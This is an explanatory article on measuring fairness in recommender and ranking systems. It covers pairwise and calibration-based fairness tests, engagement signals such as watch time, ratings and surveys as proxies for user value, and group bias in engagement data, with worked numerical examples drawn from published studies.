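A model that uses more information about each item can have the same problem. Suppose half of A's items have a 15% chance of a click and half have 5%, while in B half have 8% and half have 2%. Even if the model predicts all four probabilities exactly, it ranks clicked A items above unclicked B items 88% of the time, but clicked B items above unclicked A items only 42% of the time. It never ranks B's best items above A's best items, even when the user wants the item from B.

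A similar conflict exists for yes-or-no decisions. When the outcome is more common in one group, a classifier generally cannot both be calibrated and have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, a result that *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) cites from earlier work. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that a calibrated classifier can equalise one of these error rates, but any method that achieves this does no better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions.

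Inter-group pairwise fairness is also a single equality, and a calibrated ranker can satisfy it. Suppose the model predicts 10% for every A item, 32% for 14% of B's items and 0.6% for the rest of B. The average predictions are still 10% for A and 5% for B, and if the model is calibrated, inter-group accuracy is about 90% in both directions. But the model has to tell B's items apart much better than A's, with intra-group accuracy of 90% for B and 50% for A, so it fails intra-group fairness.

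Some researchers compare the groups' average squared error instead. This does not guarantee pairwise fairness either. Suppose users click 70% of A's items and 30% of B's, and the model again predicts each group's average:

A: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

The errors are equal, but the inter-group accuracies are again 1 and 0. Squared error penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally, although only underprediction makes an item lose its place in the ranking.

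### The case for calibration

Kallus and Zhou do not consider calibration a restrictive notion of fairness, because ordinary training already tends to produce it. It still helps show what a group loses, because adding up calibrated predictions gives the expected number of relevant items from each group in any part of the list. In the first example, with 100 candidates from each group, the top 100 places contain all ten clicks expected for A and none of the five expected for B. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) uses such counts to measure what each group loses because of the model's uncertainty.

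Calibration can also form the basis of a rival fairness test. Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023), in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness*, compare items from different groups that received nearly the same score for the same query. For group B, the measure is

matched pair gap = average of [ outcome of B item − outcome of other item ], over pairs where the B item scores lower by at most ε

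The outcome could be a click or a rating. A ranker that values both groups correctly should be almost indifferent between two such items, so a large positive gap means it undervalues B. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker's test for discrimination, which compares the candidates from each group who barely qualified.

Korevaar and colleagues tried the measure on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Users rated documentaries 0.278 stars higher on average than other films with similar scores. Recalibrating the scores for each genre reduced the gap to 0.066 stars. One reason a gap can remain is that errors for different kinds of users may cancel out when calibration is measured over all queries together.

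The two tests can disagree. The crude model with predictions of 10% and 5% fails pairwise fairness completely, but there are no pairs for the matched pair test to compare unless ε is at least 0.05. If engineers instead raise B's scores until the pairwise accuracies match, B's items may draw fewer clicks than other items with the same score, and the ranker would then fail the matched pair test for undervaluing the other group. Korevaar and colleagues acknowledge the objections that badly unfair decisions can be calibrated and that equal error rates may require deliberately worse decisions for one group, and they leave the choice of approach to whoever runs the test.

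### How Google's ranker closed the gap

In Google's production study, the penalty nearly closed the inter-group gap, partly by lowering accuracy for items outside the subgroup. Beutel and colleagues report that this accuracy fell to about the level for pairs with no subgroup items. They interpret this as a sign that the ranker no longer used the difference between subgroup items and others.

With the earlier illustrative figures, accuracy for other items would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.65, while accuracy for subgroup items would have risen from 0.60 to about 0.63. On this rough estimate, about four fifths of the narrowing of the gap came from ranking other items less accurately. This proportion follows from the published ratios and the reported similarity to non-subgroup pairs, so it doesn't depend on the absolute level of accuracy.

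Beutel and colleagues also compared exposure with users' preferences. They define exposure as the probability that the ranker places one group's item above the other group's, whichever item the user prefers. They measured preference as the share of inter-group pairs in which users clicked the subgroup's item. Before training, the two figures were about equal. After training, the subgroup's exposure was well above its share of clicks, even at lower levels of engagement.

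Some simple algebra explains the increase. Let p be the subgroup's share of clicks in inter-group pairs, a₁ the ranker's accuracy when users click the subgroup's item, and a₀ its accuracy when they click the other item. Then

exposure of subgroup = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − a₀)

The first term covers subgroup items that the ranker correctly places on top, and the second covers those it places on top by mistake. If the two accuracies are equal, at a, the formula becomes

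exposure − p = (1 − a) × (1 − 2p)

This extra exposure is positive whenever the ranker makes some mistakes and users click the subgroup's item in fewer than half of the pairs. Any imperfect ranker with equal inter-group accuracy therefore has to show a less-clicked group more often than its share of clicks, whether or not it uses Google's penalty.

With the illustrative accuracies, exposure equals the click share before training if *p* is about 32%. After training, exposure is about 44%, and the share of inter-group pairs in the correct order falls from 74% to 64%. Beutel and colleagues call the extra exposure a reasonable trade-off because it helps subgroup items reach the users who want them. They hope that more accurate models will reduce the tension. This is consistent with the formula, in which the excess exposure shrinks to zero as *a* approaches 1.

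These exposure figures pool all users, so comparisons for individual users might show the opposite, as in the recommender that Prost and colleagues tested.

### What the extra exposure means for clickbait

The same formula applies at each level of engagement. At the highest levels in Google's data, users clicked subgroup items nearly as often as other items, but at lower levels they clicked them less. Suppose the ranker's accuracy is 0.65 at every level, and the subgroup's share of clicks is 25% at a low level and 48% at a high one:

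| Engagement | Share of clicks | Exposure with equal accuracy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 42.5% | 17.5 points |
| High | 48% | 49.4% | 1.4 points |

The criterion is meant to avoid promoting clickbait, but it then forces the largest increase at low engagement, where clickbait is most likely.

The extra exposure is not necessarily clickbait, though. In the rough estimate for Google, about nine tenths of it comes from moving subgroup items that users did not click above other items that they did. At low engagement, the displaced items were ones that users opened and soon left. Replacing them might do users little harm, or even help them, but nobody knows how users would have engaged with the unclicked items. A service could avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring equal accuracy only at high engagement, which would probably take little extra exposure, judging from Google's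 data. But it would then have no protection against a ranker that favoured one group's clickbait over another's.

### Why a neutral result says little about large groups

Most of Google's live experiments found no change in overall engagement, and Beutel and colleagues find it reassuring that fairness did not reduce overall performance. But the subgroup made up only about 0.2% of items, so even a large loss of accuracy in inter-group pairs would hardly affect the total. If inter-group accuracy falls by ten percentage points and nothing else changes, the effect on overall accuracy depends on the size of the group:

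| Group's share of candidates | Inter-group share of random pairs | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 18% | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 42% | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 points |

A larger group would not necessarily cause the same ten-point fall, because the ranker would have more data about the group's items and might start with a smaller gap. Still, the experiments show only that the change did little harm when the group was very small.

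Research on marketplaces also suggests that tests in a favourable setting can miss a loss of relevance. Earlier work had found that a service could guarantee exposure to every producer without making recommendations worse for users. For example, if a service recommends one song each to 1,000 listeners and has only ten artists, it can often give every artist 100 listeners who like their music. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, tested the guarantee with longer lists, using film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data. With one recommendation per user, the guarantee reduced relevance by almost nothing. With ten, the strictest guarantee reduced the average relevance of recommendations by 15–25%.

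Each user's list has to include items below their first choice, and the loss of relevance from these substitutions adds up. Seputis and colleagues expect the loss to be smaller when users have diverse tastes, because most producers then have an audience that prefers them. In a simulation with limited stock, they also found that moderate guarantees could increase sales by directing buyers away from products that would sell out.

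These percentages don't transfer directly to pairwise fairness. An exposure guarantee applies whether or not anyone wants a producer's items, while pairwise fairness depends on what users click. The study also used offline data and assumed that users pay equal attention to every position.

### Choosing how large a gap to permit

Engineers may not need to close the gap completely. Narasimhan and colleagues compared their permitted-gap method, in which the designer limits the gap during training, with the correlation penalty on five ranking tasks. They set the limit at 0.01. In each cell, the first figure is overall pairwise accuracy and the second is the gap between groups, both on new data:

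| Ranking task and groups | No fairness training | Correlation penalty | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated items, two groups | 0.92 / 0.28 | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.86 / 0.01 |
| Business search, chains and non-chains | 0.70 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.05 | 0.68 / 0.00 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments, with and without the word "gay" | 0.97 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.01 |
| Expert search, women and men | 0.53 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.09 | 0.54 / 0.10 |
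| High-crime communities, by share of Black residents | 0.93 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.10 | 0.81 / 0.04 |

On the simulated data, the permitted-gap method was both fairer and more accurate than the penalty. For expert search, the penalty was slightly better on both counts. On the crime data, the permitted-gap method cut the gap to 0.04, but accuracy fell by twelve points, compared with two for the penalty, so the choice depends on how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. The limit applies during training, so some gaps on new data exceed 0.01.

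Fairness did not always reduce accuracy. In expert search, the original ranker relied heavily on gender to predict expertise, placing female experts above male non-experts 99% of the time but male experts above female non-experts only 3% of the time. Limiting the gap reduced the ranker's reliance on this misleading pattern in the training data, and overall accuracy rose slightly.

A gap can also shrink mainly because the ranker treats the better-off group worse. In the business search, accuracy for chains fell from 0.767 to 0.715, while accuracy for other businesses rose only from 0.706 to 0.712. Narasimhan and colleagues also tried maximising the lowest of three figures, the accuracy for each of the two groups and the overall accuracy. This raised accuracy to 0.804 for chains and 0.733 for other businesses, but the gap remained. Overall accuracy fell to 0.68 because the ranker did worse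 on businesses in neither category.

Adding requirements can reduce accuracy. When Narasimhan and colleagues limited both the inter-group and intra-group gaps in the simulated data, overall accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.75. Maximising the lowest accuracies instead gave an overall accuracy of 0.89, with the same remaining gap of 0.05. Setting limits at four engagement levels would multiply the requirements, but nobody has measured the effect.

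Narasimhan and colleagues call the 2019 definitions equivalent to theirs, but theirs leave out engagement, so none of the five comparisons measures what is lost by requiring engagement-conditioned fairness. The researchers suggest that future versions could condition on other features, and engagement could be one of them.

### Judging fairness and relevance together

A service still has to choose between rankers when one is fairer and another is more relevant. In *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing each ranker with the best combinations of fairness and relevance that the data allow. These combinations form the Pareto frontier, where neither fairness nor relevance can improve without making the other worse.

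To estimate the frontier, the researchers use records of what users liked to make the most relevant recommendations possible. They then repeatedly replace the most frequently recommended item with one that users rarely see, and record both scores after each change. A service chooses a point on the resulting curve based on how much weight it gives fairness. The best ranker is the one closest to that point.

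In a follow-up, *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen combinations of recommenders and re-ranking methods on each of six datasets. The most relevant recommendations were never also the fairest. But in two datasets, the Pareto frontier included recommendations close to the maximum on most of the fairness and relevance measures. A trade-off among existing rankers therefore doesn't prove that fairness has to reduce relevance. These near-maximum scores partly reflect how the researchers divided the two datasets and how few relevant items each user had.

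The average of the relevance and fairness scores tends to follow whichever score varies more. Rampisela and colleagues give an example in which three models have relevance scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 and fairness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the average ranks them purely by fairness. In the tests on real recommenders, the average picked a different winner from the frontier method 29% of the time.

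Ready-made measures that combine fairness and relevance have similar problems. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined nine of them and found that three mostly tracked relevance, four mostly tracked fairness and the other two behaved inconsistently. Most also produced scores concentrated at the low end of the scale, which can make very unfair recommendations look almost perfectly fair.

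All three studies concern exposure for individual items, not pairwise accuracy for groups. A service could adapt the frontier method by plotting the largest gap at any engagement level against a measure of user satisfaction. Plotting the gap against accuracy on clicks would bring back the original problem, because a ranker could score well by placing clickbait high for both groups.

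## Whether engagement after the click measures what users value

Comparing groups at equal engagement guards against clickbait only if users engage more with the items they value. Otherwise each engagement level mixes items users value with items they don't, just as the pool of all clicks does. Beutel and colleagues let each service choose its engagement measure, z. Time spent, ratings and purchases could all define the levels, but they measure different things and are available for very different shares of clicks.

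### The signals a service can choose from

| Signal | What it captures | What it misses | When a service observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Attention | Whether the user was glad to have spent it | After every click |
| Completion | Whether the user stayed to the end | How much longer the user would have stayed | After every click on an item that has an end |
| Likes and shares | A deliberate reaction | Silent satisfaction, and sharing out of anger | When a user chooses to react |
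| Ratings | A judgement after the fact | The opinions of people who do not rate | Seldom, on most services |
| Purchases | Willingness to pay | Disappointment after delivery | Only where something is for sale |
| Survey answers | The user's own answer to a chosen question | Anything the question leaves out | Very rarely |

Video services favour watch time because they record it for every view, as Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) note in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*. But people also watch videos they do not like, which *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) calls "noisy watching". For example, a slow introduction makes users spend longer finding out whether a video interests them.

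A rating records a user's judgement, but most platforms collect few ratings. De Pasquale and colleagues add that users choose which items to rate and that other people's opinions can sway their ratings. Even MovieLens, a site that exists mainly to collect film ratings, had only about 160 ratings per user in 2024, or 0.2% of possible user-film pairs.

A purchase shows what a buyer expected of an item before using it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) points out that buyers can often return a product, but nobody can recover wasted time. A shop could therefore exclude returned goods from z, while a video service has no equivalent record of which views users regretted.

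### When impulse and considered preference diverge

People's actions may not reveal what they want, though the usual argument for behavioural signals is that they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may take this as a request for more, while the guest hopes someone will move the bowl.

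In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and a visit benefits the user only as far as the considered side values it. The user views items one after another. After each item, the considered side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next item without deciding whether to stay.

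Let v be the average value of an item and W the value of what the user could otherwise do in the same time. A visit then has two phases. The user first gains v − W per item until the considered side has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing:

expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

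expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the considered side keeps the user away from the platform altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Chance of still wanting more, q | Moreishness, p | Items viewed | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two visits are equally long, so a fairness test that held session length fixed would treat them as equal, even though one of them is worth nothing to the user.

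Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit, and any higher level makes the user quit. If the platform instead improves quality, engagement and benefit rise together. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of the two is happening.

This model concerns whole sessions, whereas z belongs to one clicked item. The argument also applies to a single long video if each minute tempts the user to watch the next. It is weaker for a purchase or a rating, which normally involves some thought.

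An increase in use can be ambiguous evidence of what users value. In a field experiment on a short-video platform, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which celebrities told users to go to sleep. The platform gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and some of the increase lasted for weeks afterwards. The recommender may have discovered an unmet interest in celebrity videos, as Luo and colleagues conclude, or users may have stayed up later than they wanted to. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured use and not satisfaction.

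### Temptation in the choice of an item

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) also separate what benefits a user from what attracts one, but they study which item a user picks. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, each item has an enrichment u, the value the user gets from it, and a temptation t, its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest

choice score = λ × u + (1 − λ) × t

where λ is the weight on enrichment. A rating depends on the same two quantities, but with a larger λ, because people reflect more when they rate an item than when they choose one.

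Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a prank video has 3 and 9. With λ = 0.25, the choice scores are 3.5 and 7.5, so the user picks the prank video. With λ = 0.75, the scores that determine the ratings are 6.5 and 4.5, so the user would rate the documentary higher.

On this account, ratings make a better z than choices do. Time spent is harder to classify because continuing to watch is itself a series of choices. Anwar and colleagues assume the larger weight for ratings without measuring it. In their test on MovieLens data, they make the stronger assumption that temptation has no effect on ratings, and they have to simulate the users' clicks. Their results therefore show only what follows if ratings are more reflective.

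They also argue against simply recommending the most enriching items, because users may not choose them. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. In simulations where the alternatives outside the platform were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings, because it kept them away from those alternatives. Including temptation in a ranker's score g may therefore be justified, even if a fairness test should exclude it from z.

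### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. The platform ranked tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed.

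Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers scored that last answer as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Tweets from the engagement ranking scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, a very small advantage. Among political tweets, those from the engagement ranking scored 0.18 standard deviations lower.

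The engagement ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but the ranking barely raised users' stated preference for the tweets they saw, and lowered it for political tweets.

The study compares two ways of selecting tweets, so it does not show how much people valued the particular tweets they engaged with. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The difference between political and other tweets is the most useful result for a fairness test, because it suggests that the same engagement can mean different things depending on the topic.

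Stated preferences also have a weakness. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by their stated preferences, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

### How the length of a video distorts watch time

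Suppose one user watches all of a two-minute clip, and another gives up on a thirty-minute lecture after four minutes. Watch time puts the abandoned lecture in a higher engagement level. Using the share of the video completed creates the opposite problem, because a user who watches twenty minutes of the lecture scores below one who finishes the clip.

Zhan and colleagues studied this distortion at Kuaishou. Across more than 20 billion views, watch time rose with video length. Over eleven months, the app also showed more and more long videos, which the researchers attribute to its aim of maximising watch time. *DVR* (2022) also found that models trained to predict watch time recommended too many long videos that did not match users' preferences.

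To correct for length, Zhan and colleagues divide videos into groups of similar length and convert each watch time into a percentile within its group. A model learns to predict the percentile, which the system then converts back into minutes. The researchers measured how often each model put two videos in the right order of watch time for the same user:

| Model | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
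| Predicts minutes directly | 63.8% |
| Predicts percentiles, all lengths together | 65.6% |
| Predicts percentiles within 30 length groups | 66.9% |

More than half of the improvement came from using percentiles, and the rest came from grouping videos by length and giving the model more information about length. With 50 or 100 groups, accuracy fell again because each group had too few views.

In a one-day live test, the corrected model increased watch time by 0.746% compared with a model that predicted minutes watched directly. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly. The correction helped the ranker find videos that people would watch for longer, but there is no evidence from the test that they liked these videos more.

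A fairness test could use the percentile as z. The finished clip might be at the 80th percentile for its length and the abandoned lecture at the 20th, which would put them in different levels of z. But this treats length as irrelevant to value, and a user who enjoys thirty minutes of a lecture may well gain more than one who enjoys a two-minute clip.

Percentiles also can't distinguish between users who finish a video, because they all have the same watch time, whether they were mildly interested or would have watched for another hour. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each user would have watched if the video had been long enough. The estimate improved recommendations on three datasets and in a live test, but nobody can observe this hypothetical watch time.

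### Why an imperfect signal can still beat clicks

None of these objections shows that engagement is useless. Any signal that partly separates valued items from clickbait may improve on a click-only test.

Take the earlier example, in which users value 80% of the items they click from group A and 50% from group B. The ranker treats similar items alike, with an accuracy of 0.90 for valued items and 0.50 for clickbait. Now suppose that 90% of valued clicks lead to high engagement, but so do 20% of clicks on clickbait:

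| Clicks compared | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| High engagement | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Low engagement | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The misleading gap shrinks at both levels but does not disappear. It shrinks less at the low level because A's valued items make up a third of that level and B's only a ninth. Engineers who insisted on closing the remaining gaps would still have an incentive to raise B's clickbait, but a weaker one.

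This result assumes that the signal makes the same mistakes in both groups.

### When absorbing items reach the high-engagement level

If engagement mismeasures value differently in each group, conditioning on it can be worse than using clicks alone. Suppose users value 70% of the items they click from each group. The rest of group A's clicked items are clickbait that users leave within seconds, and the rest of group B's are videos that users watch for ten minutes and then regret. In both groups, the ranker's accuracy is 0.90 on valued items and 0.50 on the rest.

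The click-only accuracy is 0.78 for both groups, so the ranker passes. At high engagement, however, group A has only valued items and an accuracy of 0.90. All of group B's clicks fall in this level, including those on the absorbing videos, so its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78

The ranker now fails by 12 percentage points, although it treats valued items from both groups alike. To close the gap by changing only the absorbing videos, engineers would have to rank them as high as the valued ones. With A's accuracy at 0.90, three rankers would fare as follows at the high level:

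| Ranker | B's valued items | B's absorbing items | B overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks absorbing items low | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | Fails |
| Ranks absorbing items as high as valued ones | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Passes |
| Places B's valued items too low | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.90 | Passes |

A ranker that optimises watch time would probably resemble the second one, so the criterion would favour it over a ranker that protects users from videos they regret. The protective ranker would pass if absorbing videos made up the same share of both groups' highly engaged clicks. How much these videos distort the criterion's result therefore depends on how unevenly they are spread between the groups.

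### Using survey answers as the conditioning variable

A service can avoid part of this problem by asking users directly, since z does not have to be a behaviour. Facebook Reels, a short-video feed, asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. The answers are "extremely sparse", according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026).

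Such sparse answers are a serious obstacle to a fairness test. If one click in a hundred came with an answer, each group would need 400,000 clicks instead of the 4,000 in the earlier calculation.

Meta therefore trains a small model on the answers and uses it to predict how users would respond to other videos. The company compared this model with its older rules for identifying a user's interests:

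| Measure | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos identified as matches that really were | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches identified | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. The older rules were thus only a little better than picking videos at random, and slightly less accurate than calling every video a mismatch. The survey model is much better, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches are mismatches. In a live test with over ten million users, adding its predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%.

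The choice of survey question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions in 18 countries: whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth their time, and whether they were likely to return for similar posts. They report that answers to the third question shared little information with any of the usual engagement signals. This supports the case against relying on behaviour alone, although single answers are noisy too.

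A model that used only behaviour and background data correctly predicted whether a user would come back the next day 78.0% of the time. Adding the user's answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while adding the answer about time well spent left it at 78.0%. In a two-week live test, using predicted answers to the question about returning increased sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced "not interested" feedback by 2.6%.

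A signal that predicts whether users return may not measure what they value. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the considered side decides whether to visit, so returning is better evidence of benefit than a long session. But real users may also return out of habit, and Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results do not establish longer-run value to users. A service that wants z to represent value might prefer the question about time well spent, even though it does not help predict next-day visits.

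Using predicted survey answers in a fairness test carries the same risk as holding predicted engagement fixed. Meta's survey model takes the main ranker's predictions as inputs. If the ranker underestimates engagement with group B's videos, the predicted survey answers may also be too low, and the test would not detect the disparity.

A service can reduce this risk because it runs the test after users have clicked. It can train a separate model to estimate the survey answer from what the user did, including watch time, likes and "not interested" feedback, without using the ranker's predictions. It would still need enough real survey answers from each group to check that the model's errors are similar in both.

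## When engagement itself differs unfairly between groups

A group's items can draw less engagement for reasons unrelated to how much users value them. Viewers might leave a video early because of the creator's accent, or an app might offer captions only in the majority's language. If the ranker then places these items lower, a fairness test that holds engagement fixed does not flag the lower placement, because it compares them only with other items that had equally low engagement.

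### When the conditioning variable stands in for the group

Ritov and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the conditioning variable is a proxy for the sensitive attribute and the test permits the discrimination it was meant to detect. Suppose an insurer sets prices by zip code alone. Everyone in a zip code pays the same, so prices satisfy conditional parity given zip code, however much the insurer charges in minority neighbourhoods. In a segregated city, zip code largely reveals a driver's race, and Ritov and colleagues call conditional parity "vacuous" in such a case.

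Engagement is seldom so close a proxy, since every group has some items that users engage with and some that they abandon. But it can still carry part of an unfair difference. Suppose users value 80% of the items they click from group A and 80% of those from group B, and the rest is clickbait that they leave at once. All of A's valued items register high engagement, but prejudice or product design halves that share for B. The ranker's accuracy is 0.90 at high engagement and 0.50 at low engagement, for both groups and whether or not the user valued the item:

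| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on valued items, high engagement | 80% | 40% |
| Clicks on valued items, low engagement | 0% | 40% |
| Clicks on clickbait, low engagement | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy at high engagement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy at low engagement | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy for all clicks | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy for valued items | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The ranker satisfies engagement-conditioned pairwise fairness, yet it places B's valued items much less accurately than A's. If d is the share of a group's valued items that register low engagement, the hidden gap is

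hidden gap = (d for B − d for A) × (accuracy at high engagement − accuracy at low engagement)

which here is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The click-only test does report a gap, of 16 percentage points.

The service cannot tell from its click records that anything is wrong, because the records would be the same if users valued only 40% of the items they clicked from B and the other 60% were clickbait. In that case the ranker would be treating the groups alike, and it should pass the conditioned test.

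### Group bias in what people engage with

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied whether engagement carries this kind of bias. Their hypothesis is that people favour their own group more when they act quickly than when they deliberate. In their model, an item has a value u to the user, and the user discounts this value by a share b if the item comes from another group:

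chance of engaging = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) for the user's own group

chance of engaging = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b))) for another group

With u = 2 and b = 0.5, the chances are 88% and 73%, although the user would value both items equally. The model assumes that b is larger for rushed choices.

A laboratory experiment first tested whether haste increases bias in people's own choices. Participants chose films recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested a race and gender. Some had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes. Among 981 people, rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if its recommender belonged to their own group. Unhurried participants were 1.4 points more likely to do so, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no significant preference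 for their own group in either condition. The evidence that haste increases bias is therefore mixed.

Rankers trained on these choices showed the pattern more clearly. In the first experiment, a ranker trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher, while one trained on unhurried choices placed them about 1 position higher. In the second, the advantages were 3.3 and 1.9 positions. A small difference in predicted clicks can move an item several places if many items have similar scores.

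Agan and colleagues then audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens while interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each News Feed and the apparent race of the people who posted them. The users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each of these people's posts. At equal ratings, posts from the user's own racial group ranked 1.19 positions higher. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the advantage was 1.11 positions.

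Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias in either country. The researchers attribute this to people thinking harder about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to, and a separate survey of 300 people supported this. But the comparison is imperfect because the two algorithms differ in other ways, and users rated how familiar a suggested friend was, not how much they wanted the suggestion.

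For a fairness test that conditions on engagement, the most relevant figures come from a subsample of 104 American users:

| Posts | Share from the user's own group |
|---|---|
| Ten that the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| First ten that Facebook showed | 50.5% |
| Last ten that the user reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Engagement thus favoured the user's own group by about 15 percentage points more than stated preference did. Part of this difference may come from what Facebook had shown these users earlier, since they could react only to posts they saw. People may also react to a close friend's post out of courtesy.

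This bias runs in both directions, so its effect on a group's creators depends on who watches. Suppose valued items register high engagement 80% of the time when the viewer belongs to the creator's group and 60% of the time otherwise. If 90% of viewers belong to group A and everyone sees the same mix of items, the rates are

A's items: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

B's items: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 60% = 62%

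With equal numbers of viewers from each group, both rates would be 70%. The smaller group therefore loses engagement even if its members are as biased as everyone else. A personalised recommender that shows B's items mostly to B's members would reduce the loss, but would also keep those items from other viewers.

### How rank affects later engagement

An item's position also affects how people respond to it. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Participants chose up to three posts they wanted to read more about. The odds of choosing a post were about 40% lower in positions six to ten than at the top, although only 4.6% of participants said position had influenced them. Position did not detectably change how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants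 thought a post was.

Posts shown higher in a feed also tend to get more likes. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed of posts about research papers on the social network Bluesky. Users were four times as likely to like the first post as one that never appeared above fifth place. The feed lists the newest posts first, so a ranker placing better posts higher cannot explain the difference. However, newer posts may attract more likes because they are new, and many users probably never scrolled to the fifth post.

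The variable z measures engagement after the click, and neither study shows that users engage less with a low-ranked item once they have opened it. The unchanged opinions in the Reddit experiment suggest that rank may have only a small direct effect on this engagement. Google's fairness experiment also displays the two items of each pair in random order, so position is unlikely to create a difference in engagement between groups there.

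But random order cannot undo the effects of earlier rankings. Creators whose videos have ranked low for years may have fewer followers, and viewers may stop watching sooner when they don't know the creator. The ranker is also trained on engagement that its own past rankings produced. In the bedtime-video experiment, Luo and colleagues changed the ranking of at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use of the platform rose by about 2% during the campaign week, and the recommender adapted what it showed people.

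In another laboratory experiment by Agan and colleagues, some participants chose from a list ordered by a ranker trained on rushed choices, and others from a randomly ordered list. Participants who saw the ranker's list favoured recommendations from their own group more strongly than the others did. The researchers call this a "double penalty" because people see fewer items from other groups and choose fewer of those they see.

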